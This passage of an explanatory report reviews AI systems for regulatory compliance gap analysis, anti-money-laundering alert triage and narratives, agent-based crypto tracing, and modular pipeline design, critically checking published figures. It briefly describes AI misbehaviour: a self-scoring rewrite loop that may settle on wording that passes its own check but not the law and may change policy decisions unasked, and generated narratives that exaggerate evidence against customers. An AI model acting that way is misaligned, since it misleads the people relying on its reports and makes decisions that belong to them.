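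The type match lets "credit institution" in a law correspond to "bank" in a policy. If the best-matching clause scores below a threshold, a language model labels the case as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap, and writes an explanation and a recommended action. This model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is old and very small by 2026 standards. A separate checker compares each sentence of the explanation with the source provisions. The explanations were faithful to their sources in 97% of cases where an obligation had no cross-references, but in 85% where it had three or more.

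Guo and colleagues tested gap detection on 423 pairs of obligations and policies from a single institution. ComplianceNLP scored an F1 of 87.7 out of 100. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 84.2 with retrieval but without the map. Removing the map lowered ComplianceNLP's score by 4.6 points. But this test gave the system obligations that experts had already extracted. When it had to extract them itself, from 150 documents, mistakes in the second component carried over into the third and F1 fell to 83.4. Most of the drop came from the extractor misjudging where a long legal term begins or ends.

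For live use, Guo and colleagues lowered δ from 0.6 to 0.45. They report that this cut missed obligations from 2.1 to 0.7 per 100-page document but raised false alerts from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. Analysts preferred the lower setting because a single missed gap damaged their confidence in the system more than extra alerts did.

This trade-off does not follow from the published rule. If the system flags obligations whose best score is *below* δ, a lower δ should produce fewer flags and more misses. For example, if clause 6.2 had a similarity of 0.7 to the new law and a type match of 0.8, it would score 0.56, and the system would flag it at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.45. The same problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where an analyst confirmed a gap with a score of 0.52 that the rule would not have flagged at the live setting.

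The test results at the lower threshold are also inconsistent. The recall figures imply that the system labelled about 393 of the 423 pairs correctly, or 93%. But precision was at most 88.4% for any of the three labels, and if each pair gets one label, the overall share of correct labels can't exceed the highest of the three precision figures. Either the description of the system or some of the figures must be wrong. The counts from live use don't depend on these test results, but another company could not use the paper to set its own threshold.

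### Four months alongside the analysts

From October 2025 to January 2026, ComplianceNLP ran alongside the existing manual process at an unnamed financial institution. It processed 9,847 regulatory updates and flagged 1,243 potential gaps. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of these, a precision of 90.7%. The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed, including three critical and 11 major ones. Nearly half of the 47 involved chains of Basel III amendments. The system also found 24 gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged.

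Guo and colleagues also ran a user study in which 12 analysts handled 96 updates both by hand and with the system. Average time fell from 47 minutes to 12, and later settled at about 15. The analysts reached the same conclusion both ways on 89 of the 96 updates. The study was small, and the analysts knew when they were using the system, which might have made them work faster or check harder.

Over the four months, every measure of quality improved:

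| Month | Flags that analysts confirmed | Estimated recall | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2% | 94.1% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 95.3% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 96.8% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 97.3% | 6.1% |

The analysts fully re-verified 78% of the system's outputs in the first month but only 23% by the fourth, mostly severe findings and those that involved several bodies of rules.

The first and last columns of the table are nearly the same measurement, since an analyst who doesn't override a flag has usually confirmed it. Both would improve if the system got better or if the analysts stopped checking. If errors are spread evenly and analysts catch only the errors in outputs they re-verify, an override rate of 11.4% with 78% re-verified implies that 14.6% of outputs were wrong. Had the system not improved, re-verifying 23% would have produced an override rate of 3.4% in the fourth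 month. The actual rate was 6.1%, so by this rough calculation the drop in checking is large enough to account for the whole fall in overrides.

The analysts focused their checks on the riskiest outputs, as a sensible reviewer with limited time would. They also had evidence on which to base their trust, because Guo and colleagues retrained the system twice during the run and published a weekly comparison of its successes and failures with those of the manual process. In the first two weeks, 34% of analysts accepted outputs without verifying them independently. The institution then began weekly exercises with deliberately seeded errors and made the system display its confidence, and by the third month the figure was 12%. Guo and colleagues don't report the share of seeded errors that analysts caught each month, which would help show whether the analysts trusted the system too much.

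Rising recall is better evidence of real improvement, because it depends on what a separate manual process found. But the 96% estimate leaves out any gaps that both the system and the manual process missed. It means that the system found 1,127 of the 1,174 gaps that at least one of them found. Guo and colleagues calculate that recall would still be 95.6% if the manual process caught only 90% of gaps, but this assumes that people and software miss different things. Their data give some reason to doubt that assumption. In the earlier test, the system most often missed full gaps because the law implied a duty without stating it, and the experts who labelled the training data disagreed most about references that the law left implicit. If both missed another 100 gaps, recall would be 88%.

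Part of the time saving also comes from analysts checking fewer outputs. They spent 22 minutes on an update in the first month and 12 in the fourth. If less checking explains that whole difference, re-verifying an output takes about 18 minutes, and an analyst who re-verified everything would need about 26 minutes per update. Leaving outputs unchecked would then account for up to 14 of the 35 minutes saved by the fourth month, so most of the saving from the 47-minute baseline would remain even with full checking.

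The system didn't save money during the run. The manual process had cost $45,000 a month. With the system, analysts cost $37,000 and computing $11,200, so the total was 7% higher, which Guo and colleagues attribute to people still reviewing every output. They don't explain why the analysts' cost fell by only 18% when their time per update fell by about two thirds. They project savings of 26% in the next phase and 55% in the one after, when people would review only critical and major findings. Computing costs stay the same in these projections, so all the savings come from people reviewing less. This run can't show that the lighter review is safe, because the manual process found the 47 missed gaps. Once that process stops, similar gaps will go unnoticed and the measured recall will be meaningless. Guo and colleagues plan to audit a random 5% of low-severity outputs, which would replace only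 part of what the manual process provided.

Wu works for Stellaris AI Limited, which supported the research along with the University of Hong Kong. The institution's policies are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. In a small trial on 87 pairs from a second bank, the system achieved an F1 of 84.1, and 86.3 after adapting to 50 examples of that bank's wording.

### Four other designs

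Other researchers have automated parts of the same chain. *An Automated Framework for Cybersecurity Policy Compliance Assessment Against Security Control Standards* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) presents PROPARAG, later renamed PACE, which checks an organisation's security policies against a NIST catalogue of controls. *LLM-Based Detection of Policy-Regulation Conflicts in Philippine Financial Compliance* (Yamzon, Garcia and colleagues) looks for internal policies that contradict regulators' manuals. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tests whether models do better when they can look up the rules. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) presents an agent that scores texts against 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international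 documents.

| Study | Test material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 423 pairs of obligations and policies | F1 87.7, or 83.4 from raw documents (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) |
| Saha and Shukla | 1,007 controls, at each of two organisations | F1 88.5 and 82.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Yamzon and colleagues | 323 policies and four manuals | Precision 62% and 63% with two ways of searching |
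| Mariyanayagam | 93 security risks | Correct ISO clause in 80% of cases (GPT-5.1) and 85% (Claude Opus 4.6), with retrieval |
| Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault | 15 short texts | All 15 correct (gpt-oss-120b) |

The scores can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The perfect score, 15 out of 15, is the least informative. The 15 texts were statements by imaginary governments, and those that broke the law did so bluntly, for example by announcing an embargo on all medicines for civilians. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault point out that a model might recognize such violations without consulting any law, and that a model with a true accuracy of 80% could still get all 15 right. Every text scored either at least 0.88 or at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test gives no evidence about partly compliant texts, the kind that most policy revision deals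 with.

Their agent includes retrieval but hardly uses it. At startup, it fetches the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and summarises them. It then judges every text using that same summary, whether the text is about privacy or sanctions.

In Mariyanayagam's experiment, GPT-5.1 named the right clause of ISO 27002, a widely used security standard, for 43% of the risks from memory and for 80% with retrieval, which let it look up the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 85% either way, presumably because it had learned the standard in training. The experiment also used guidance that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in June 2025. Neither model named a single correct clause of it from memory, and with retrieval they found about a third. Newer models will know more rules from memory, but a company revises its policies because a rule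 has just changed, and recent changes are the least likely to be in a model's training data.

Retrieval alone was not enough for ENISA's guidance. The search put the right clause among its five candidates in 63% of cases, and the models then picked the wrong candidate almost half the time. Saha and Shukla found a similar difference between finding relevant text and judging it. At the first organisation they studied, a model that received the policies without a search step scored an F1 of 50.5, and adding a search raised this to 64.9. The score reached 88.5 when the model also decided how well the policies covered a control before describing gaps and suggesting changes.

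Search by similarity can also miss contradictions. *Policy Central* (2026), a study of police policies, notes that two rules can conflict without being worded alike. If a separate travel policy at the pump maker forbids visits to suppliers without a year's notice, it may conflict with the new duty to reassess after an incident, but it shares almost no vocabulary with clause 6.2. This may be one reason the Philippine task was hard. The manuals there ran to as much as 1.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. One method searched ordinary passages and the other, called RAPTOR, searched a tree of summaries. RAPTOR's outputs were more faithful to the sources and used about 23% less text, but with either method more than a third of the reported conflicts were false alarms. That rate does not account for conflicts that both methods missed.

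The hardest judgement in several of these studies was whether a policy covers a rule fully or only in part. Saha and Shukla's two expert annotators disagreed mostly about this, typically when a policy required something, such as a review of system access, without saying who does it or how often. Treating partial coverage as full gives false assurance, while the opposite error creates unnecessary work. Mariyanayagam's figures show how common the second error can be. GPT-5.1 with retrieval reached 98.9% accuracy on coverage under a relaxed measure, which accepts "partially covered" when the right answer is "covered", but only 65.6% under the strict measure. The counts behind these figures imply that it judged all but one of the uncovered and partly covered risks correctly but called all 31 fully covered risks only partly covered, so an organisation using it would not learn which policies were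 already good enough.

### How well does AI draft the new wording?

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that drafting may be what language models currently do best in public policymaking. Surprisingly little of the research on compliance tests it. *ReCon* (2026) compares language-model systems for cybersecurity compliance. Most of those it lists check policies, answer questions or prepare audits, and one generates security policies for industrial control systems.

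Saha and Shukla came closest to testing revision. Their system identified gaps in policies and recommended what to add, such as a named owner or a review interval, but it didn't produce finished clauses. On a scale of 1 to 5, experts rated the gaps it identified at 4.3 and 4.1 for the two organisations, but its recommendations at only 3.7 and 3.5. Saha and Shukla explain that the right change may depend on legal duties, existing responsibilities and appetite for risk, which don't appear in the policy documents.

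Mariyanayagam's system wrote replacement text for descriptions of risks and safeguards, but not for whole policies. One expert rated its drafts for the ISO standard, and the median rating was 5 out of 5 both with and without retrieval. Yet the system had chosen the wrong ISO clause in 32 of the 120 cases the expert reviewed, so a draft can be relevant and practical but address the wrong requirement. In seven of 11 written comments, the expert called the rewritten risk descriptions too wordy, and in one case the rewriting had changed what the risk was. A second model, acting as judge, preferred the drafts made with retrieval in 81% of comparisons, but the expert's ratings did not show this difference.

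ComplianceNLP's recommendations went untested, and one of the paper's examples shows why they need a test. The system read a MiFID II rule as requiring an investment firm to reassess a client's knowledge and experience "at each advisory interaction". It correctly reported that the firm's policy did not require this, but recommended adding only "periodic" reassessment. A firm could follow that advice by reassessing clients once a year and still have the gap. The analyst confirmed the gap and sent it to a policy committee, which would have to notice that the recommendation might not close it.

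The Canadian agent goes furthest towards automatic revision. If a text scores 0.80 or less, the model uses its own explanation of the failure to rewrite it, then scores it again. After three failed rewrites, it refers the case to a person. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault did not evaluate this loop, and they leave for later work the question of whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning. Because the same model writes and scores the text, the loop may stop at wording that scores well but does not satisfy the law. It could also change decisions without being asked to. For example, no rewording can make the embargo on medicines lawful while keeping the embargo, so a version that passes must announce a different policy, and the government would have to decide whether to adopt it.

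*In With the Old* (2026) sets up an experiment on a more cautious method, in which a model checks a text against a list of requirements, prompts the user for anything missing and adds the answers to the text. The paper deals with legal forms for the public, but the method would suit clause 6.2. The model would prompt the head of compliance to say how quickly the company wants to respond to an incident, instead of filling in "five working days" itself. The person accountable for that decision would then make it before the draft is written, while it is still clear that there is a decision to make.

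None of these studies properly tested drafting. A proper test would give experts an old policy, a new rule and several redrafts, some by lawyers and some by models, without saying which were which. The experts would check whether each redraft brought the policy into line with the new rule, left its other duties intact, was consistent with the company's other policies and committed the company only to what it could do.

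Approval also takes time, and the old policy stays in force until the new one is approved. If the pump maker's agents use clause 6.2 to decide when to reassess a supplier, they will keep reviewing Northmoor "periodically", or not at all, until someone signs the revision. The company therefore needs to give the agents an interim instruction and the approver a deadline. Otherwise there will be pressure to rush the approval, which is the one step that was meant to involve human judgement.

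## How is AI used to screen customers and investigate suspicious payments?

The pump maker may check a few hundred suppliers a year, but a bank has to monitor every customer and payment for money laundering (moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear legitimate) and for people under government sanctions. Staff could not review them all, so software selects the small fraction they see.

### From a payment to a report

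Suppose a customer who normally receives one salary a month gets €9,000 in a week from 14 people who have never paid them before, and sends nearly all of it abroad within hours. The customer may be a money mule (someone whose account criminals use to move stolen money) or may have collected contributions for a group holiday.

Banks run two kinds of automated check. Sanctions screening compares names with official lists. Transaction monitoring looks for suspicious patterns, either with fixed rules, such as a limit on transfers to new payees within a set number of days, or with a statistical model that gives each customer a score. A match or a high score raises an alert. An analyst then closes the alert as harmless, keeps the customer under watch, or escalates the alert to a full investigation, called a case. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities, which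 American banks do by filing a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Closing a case without filing a suspicious activity report is also a decision. In December 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, ordered Bank of America to record the key facts behind each such decision. The OCC's *Consent Order* also requires written standards for closing different types of alert.

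AI can rank the alerts, write the narrative that explains a case to the analyst, or carry out the investigation itself.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector that sounds excellent can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its detector flags 90% of the launderers and 1% of the 999,000 honest customers. It flags 900 launderers and 9,990 honest customers, so only 900 of its 10,890 alerts are right, a precision of about 8%.

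In general, if a share π of customers are criminals, and the detector flags a share r of the criminals and a share f of everyone else, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. For half of this bank's alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest customer in 1,000. With only 100 launderers, the original detector's precision would fall below 1%, although the detector would be no worse.

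An analyst at such a bank closes 11 false alerts for every one that matters, and soon learns to expect the next one to be false. Because real crime is rare, test results are also hard to apply to a working bank, since researchers often test detectors on data in which crime is much more common.

### Ranking the alerts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system for finding money mules at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. The system calculates 280 features for each customer, such as the ratio of activity in the past week to activity in the past 180 days. LightGBM, a model that combines many small decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the customer is a mule. The bank's older rules mostly tested one feature at a time, but mules tend to show several mildly unusual features at once.

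Over one month of live use, with three full-time analysts, the bank compared the new system with the five rule-based reports it already had:

| | Rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts (calculated) | about 82 | about 33 |

This is a large improvement, and it comes from real customers, but some of the figures are unclear. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe analysts reviewing 100 of the model's cases a week for four weeks, which would total 400. They also report "60% incremental adverse detection" without explaining how it relates to the rough doubling of confirmed cases.

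The number of mules the system missed is more important, but the available test can't fully measure it. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 82% on earlier data, counting only customers whom somebody had reviewed. The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. A mule who ranks 5,000th gets no review, so the test can't count that mule as a miss. The training data have a related weakness, because the team made mules rarer in the data by adding customers whom nobody had investigated and labelling them as innocent. Any undetected mules among them trained the model to treat their behaviour as normal.

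Language models can also sort anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared several methods on artificial data, mainly 20,000 alerts modelled on the records of a real bank, Spar Nord. The paper's full system fetches evidence about each alert, has a language model recommend an outcome with citations, and then tests whether the recommendation depends on the cited evidence. The last two columns below show the workload these results imply for a batch containing 100 truly suspicious alerts.

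| Method | Precision | Recall | Alerts escalated | Suspicious ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% | 433 | 78 |
| Decision trees | 42% | 66% | 157 | 66 |
| Model of the payment network | 46% | 71% | 154 | 71 |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 194 | 60 |
| Language model with retrieval | 49% | 73% | 149 | 73 |
| Full system | 53% | 75% | 142 | 75 |

The full system makes 291 fewer escalations than the rules and misses three more suspicious alerts. The language model did poorly on its own. Torres and colleagues describe their models in the set-up only as a large general-purpose one and a smaller, cheaper one, so the 31% is a poor guide to what a current model could do unaided. The gain from retrieval is more likely to last, because even an excellent model has no access to a customer's history unless someone supplies it.

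The data also limited the study. Synthetic alerts are labelled only as suspicious or normal, so the researchers had to use a band of scores or a fixed threshold to create the middle category, "monitor", which is where a real bank's customers who are hard to classify would fall.

### Writing the case narrative

At first, OCBC's analysts received the model's score with a bar chart, made using a method called SHAP, that showed how much each feature raised or lowered the score. They found the charts slow to read, so the bank now uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, to turn the ten most influential features into a few sentences. The analysts told Zhang and colleagues that these explanations reduced the effort of triage, though nobody timed their work, and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor.

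Zhang and colleagues reproduce one model-generated narrative that cites a surge in payments over the past week and the customer's five open accounts. It adds that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be using established accounts for crime. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a money mule.

The narrative treats a 32-year relationship with the bank as a red flag, though a long history would normally count in a customer's favour. The most influential feature in OCBC's model is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the narrative may have mistaken the customer's age for the length of the relationship. Even if the analyst was right about this customer, the supposed 32-year relationship is a bad reason for the conclusion.

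The instructions encourage this kind of writing. The model is told to give red flags that explain the score, and the output format has fields for red flags, reasons and evidence. It is not told to give innocent explanations, even though some of the ten features may have lowered the customer's score. A second narrative describes 97 different senders in 180 days as suspicious. A small online shop could easily have as many. An analyst who looked at the payments first might think of that before suspecting crime, but after reading the narrative they would have to argue against its conclusion.

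Zhang and colleagues recognise that a narrative may influence an analyst's judgement. OCBC leaves the final decision to trained analysts and has staff review the narratives periodically. But the 89% success rate can't show whether the narratives influence analysts, because the analysts who confirm the alerts have also read them. If only 242 of the 302 customers were mules, and the narratives led analysts to confirm 27 innocent ones as well, the bank would still record 269 confirmations, or 89%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a better model is the more likely explanation for most of the improvement. Confirmed cases also go back into the training data, so a mistaken confirmation would train the model to flag similar people.

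The bank had independent evaluators score the narratives without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.9 for completeness. The most common faults across the three models tested included exaggerating a feature's influence, occasionally tenfold, and misunderstanding the ratio of money in to money out. All 20 test cases were confirmed mules, so the test could not show how often a narrative makes an innocent customer sound guilty, which is the most damaging error.

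Torres and colleagues try to prevent one-sided narratives. Their model has to list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence, and a checking program rejects citations to documents that don't exist and amounts that don't match the records. Another check removes an important piece of evidence and runs the model again. If the model relied on that evidence, its reasoning should change. The full system responded properly in 76% of these tests, compared with 57% for a version with retrieval but without the extra checks. In the other 24%, an analyst would have read an explanation that did not reflect what drove the recommendation.

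*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help working fraud analysts make better decisions. The study predates explanations written by language models and compared three explanation methods, including SHAP. The analysts reviewed real transactions with the data alone, then with a model's score, and then with the score and an explanation. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. With an explanation, they were more accurate than with just the score, but less accurate than with only the data.

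In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) reworked the experiment to resemble the analysts' real job more closely and found no evidence that the explanations were useful. The apparent benefit in the earlier study had depended on how the researchers set up the task.

Both experiments are old and tested lists of features rather than prose. A paragraph is easier to understand than a chart, so it might help more. It might also persuade more, which is a risk if the narrative is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of non-experts found narratives based on SHAP convincing. OCBC could test this by giving analysts a mix of known mules and known innocent customers, attaching the narrative to a random half, and comparing the analysts' decisions and speed with and without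 it.

### Investigating alone

An agent can go beyond writing a narrative for an existing alert and choose which accounts to examine. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025. Every transfer is public on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger, but thieves split the money among many accounts and swap it for other currencies. The agent starts with an average of 14 known transfers. It searches account histories, looks for swaps and splits, and chooses where to search next. When it decides to stop, or has nearly used up its 50 rounds, it submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the laundering.

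GPT-6 Astra, a leading model in late 2026, ran each case once. Its precision averaged 80.8% across the cases and its recall 59.7%. It did well in many of them. In the theft from Vulcan Forged, for example, it submitted 712 transfers, all correct, or 65% of the total. It followed the stolen tokens through a conversion into another currency and out to new accounts.

The average conceals a huge difference between small and large cases:

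| Incident | Laundering transfers | Submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.3% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |

The average gives each case equal weight, whatever its size. Across all 24 cases combined, the agent found about 12,000 of some 692,000 laundering transfers, or 1.7%. This combined figure is a harsh measure, because three very large cases account for most of the transfers and 50 rounds of searching could never cover them. There was no human investigator for comparison, and a person working by hand would not get through 431,719 transfers either.

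A reviewer who checked every transfer on the Bybit list would find about 94% of them correct and might reasonably conclude that the investigation was good. Nothing on the list would reveal the other 197,000 transfers. The agent gives a reason for stopping, so a sensible reviewer would read that first and ask which branches it left unexplored.

In the Bitpoint case, by contrast, the agent found nearly all the laundering but also submitted about 600 transfers that the answer key does not count as laundering. Some of these may belong in the key, because it comes from earlier researchers who could have missed transfers too. But in a live investigation, each wrongly submitted transfer could bring an innocent account holder under suspicion.

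Fu and colleagues also report that, on average, 84.7% of relevant transfers appeared somewhere in the agent's search results, but the agent did not report all of them. In the BadgerDAO case, all 189 relevant transfers appeared in its searches, yet it submitted only six, and the only correct one was the clue it had started with. But omissions are not always mistakes. In another case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw and left out had a value of zero.

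### Alerts that never reach an analyst

An analyst can't correct a decision about a customer the system never flags for review. Two enforcement cases show how long ordinary automated systems can keep missing such customers.

The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), found that Starling Bank's screening system had checked customers against only a fraction of the names on the official sanctions list since 2017. By the time the bank noticed in January 2023, it had grown from about 43,000 customers to millions, and the FCA found that its controls had not kept pace. Starling had also agreed in 2021 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but then opened more than 54,000 such accounts. The FCA fined the bank £29 million.

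A screening list can be incomplete even when no AI is involved. This fault produces no false alarms or backlog, so everything looks normal to analysts, but it is very easy to test for. Even if the system had covered half the list, five test customers with names picked at random from the full list would have had about a 97% chance of exposing the gap.

In October 2026, US authorities imposed penalties of more than $1.21 billion on Bank of America, which admitted wilfully breaking anti-money-laundering law. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) summarises the order from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. The problem was the threshold for opening a case. The bank's monitoring system gave points to alerts, added them up for each group of related alerts, and generally opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Some high-risk factors were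 worth a single point, so a customer who triggered nothing else would have needed 20 such alerts before an investigator looked.

The bank tested groups that scored just under the 20-point threshold and found that between 38% and 45% led to a SAR when someone investigated them. In the example of the million customers, only 8% of alerts were right, so the groups the bank was leaving uninvestigated were unusually likely to merit a report. In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes had a manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the new version concluded that the system was "working as intended". The bank kept the threshold until December 2023. After lowering it, the bank reviewed past activity and found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion.

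Staffing helps to explain the delay. According to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026), the bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, or roughly one investigation per new employee per working day. The OCC had already found in 2024 that the bank systemically failed to set appropriate thresholds and had too few resources for investigations. The bank neither admitted nor denied those findings at the time.

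*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes another mechanism in the same bank. Once an analyst had cleared an alert as false, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, and nobody had to review that decision when circumstances changed.

Crowley and Priamursky, lawyers who advise investment funds, say it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. The system followed fixed rules that the bank's own investigators had programmed. They argue that if readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools that are harder to validate carry even greater risks. This argument is only partly convincing, because the bank's own tests had repeatedly found the problem, so a lack of understanding of the rules did not cause the failure. The same test would work on a model that nobody can read. OCBC, for example,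 could investigate a random sample of customers who score below its threshold of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because a lower one would produce more alerts than three analysts could handle, so OCBC, too, would need more analysts if the sample showed that the model was missing suspicious customers.

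## What is gained and lost by splitting the work among modules?

Bank of America's 20-point threshold was a separate part of its monitoring system, so staff could test it without changing anything else. The main reason to build a tool from modules is that people can inspect, test and replace one part at a time. The drawbacks are that each module has to work with whatever the previous one passed on, and staff may struggle to tell which module caused a mistake.

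### Four ways to check Northmoor

Suppose the pump maker wants software to read everything about Northmoor Circuits and recommend whether to approve it. The simplest design is a single call to a language model, with all 300 pages in one prompt. The second is a fixed pipeline, which runs its steps in an order set by a programmer: search, extract the facts, compare them with the warning signs, score the risk and write the recommendation. Vanguard-MAS mostly works this way, although its name refers to agents. The third is an agent with tools, which receives the goal and decides what to search for next. In the fourth, a coordinating agent assigns one agent to investigate the company's ownership, another its security and a third its lawsuits, then combines their answers.

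*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as something that plans, acts and observes the result in a repeating loop. Neither of the first two designs contains an agent by this definition.

| Design | What a person can inspect | What they can replace | What they can test | Where they can stop it |
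|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The documents and the answer | The model or the prompt | The answer only | Before or after the call |
| Fixed pipeline | The output of every step | Any one step, if the new one keeps the same format | Each step, and the whole | Between any two steps |
| One agent with tools | A log of searches, different for every file | The model, a tool or the instructions | The whole, over repeated runs | At any action that needs approval |
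| Several agents and a coordinator | A log for each agent, plus their messages | Any one agent, though the others may react differently to the new one | Each agent, and the whole over repeated runs | At the coordinator, if the software also halts work already handed out |

The pipeline does best in nearly every column, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether a fixed workflow would be enough before they turn to agents. But a pipeline handles only the cases its designer foresaw. If Northmoor's website and the public register list different head offices, a pipeline with no step for conflicting addresses carries on regardless. An agent might look for a second company with the same name, but it might also ignore the conflict, and it might act differently if someone repeats the check.

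### A pipeline that reports its gaps

*A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes a pipeline that a Greek investment fund uses to research companies. The paper calls the pipeline's components "agents", but the steps run in a fixed order and never loop back.

An analyst picks a company and clicks once. One model writes a short profile and another lists the best sources for the company's sector. Two more research the market and competitors in parallel, and two others look for recent news and investment signals. Separately, ordinary software uses the company's registration number to download its filings from the Greek business registry and converts the scanned pages into text. Two models summarise the accounts and the changes in the company's structure, citing the document and page. Three final models turn all this into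 a report with attractiveness scores and recommendations.

When a company has no Greek registration number, usually because it is foreign, the pipeline searches commercial databases such as Crunchbase. If those have no figure either, it prints "Not Found" in place of the figure, in the same format as a real entry. The analyst can therefore tell an official figure from a commercial one or a missing one. Alexandrou and Pramatari reason that a missing figure does less harm than a plausible one that nobody can verify.

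That is a sensible rule, but it covers only one kind of failure. If the software misreads a digit in a scanned balance sheet, the report will present the wrong number as official. A Greek company whose number is missing from the fund's own records will take the route meant for foreign companies. Alexandrou and Pramatari also don't explain how the attractiveness scores treat a missing figure, so a gap that is obvious in one part of the report may be hidden in another. Nothing in the paper supports their conclusion that such systems can reach a reliability that used to require human analysts, since they did not test the reports' accuracy or measure how much they vary from run to run, and only one fund has used the system.

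### Models that guess

The "Not Found" flag also depends on a model reporting that it found nothing, and models vary widely in this. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers to factual questions, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answered the most questions correctly, 67%, and scored 43 on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 24% wrong, so it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

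A low rate is not enough to recommend a model, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. Artificial Analysis gave its best overall scores to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, not to MiniCPM5-1B. The benchmark also tests recall, whereas a module that extracts facts is given the document and should need to guess less. The pump maker would learn more by asking each candidate model 50 questions about old supplier files, including 20 whose answers aren't in the files.

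Modules have an advantage over a single call here because the pump maker can use a cautious model to extract Northmoor's ownership and a more knowledgeable one to suggest what else to search for. With a single call, it has to accept one model's tendencies for the whole job.

### Five stages at 95%

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, and each is right 95% of the time when its input is right. About 77% of files (0.95⁵) would then be fully correct. To raise that to 95%, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

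Now add a checker that catches 60% of the bad files and rejects no good ones, and suppose staff correct whatever it catches. It finds 136 of the 226, which raises the share of correct files to 91%. If the checker shares the stages' blind spots and catches only 20%, it finds 45, and the share rises to just 82%. (A checker that rejects no good files is also optimistic. One that wrongly rejected 5% of them would make staff reopen another 39 files.)

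The assumption that errors are independent is weak, and it matters far more for the checker than for the stages. One error in a chain may well cause three more, but the file was already wrong after the first, so the 77% figure doesn't change. If errors cluster in difficult files, more files come out fully correct. Suppose every stage handles 800 easy files perfectly and gets 75% of 200 hard ones right. Each stage is still right 95% of the time on average, but about 847 of the 1,000 files come out fully correct.

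All 153 bad files are hard ones, perhaps because the evidence is thin or two companies share a name. Whatever led the stages to err will probably affect the checker too, so a checker that caught 60% of ordinary mistakes in a trial could catch far fewer in these files.

Adding a second checker doesn't necessarily help. In the original example, two independent checkers that each catch 60% would together miss 36 of the 226 bad files. If the second misses exactly what the first misses, they would miss 90. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, chance alone would produce 33%. Agreement between two modules about Northmoor is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views separately, especially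 if both modules run on the same model.

Even per-stage accuracy can mislead, because developers often test a stage on clean input. ComplianceNLP lost about four points of F1 when it had to extract obligations itself instead of receiving them from experts.

### Comparing the designs

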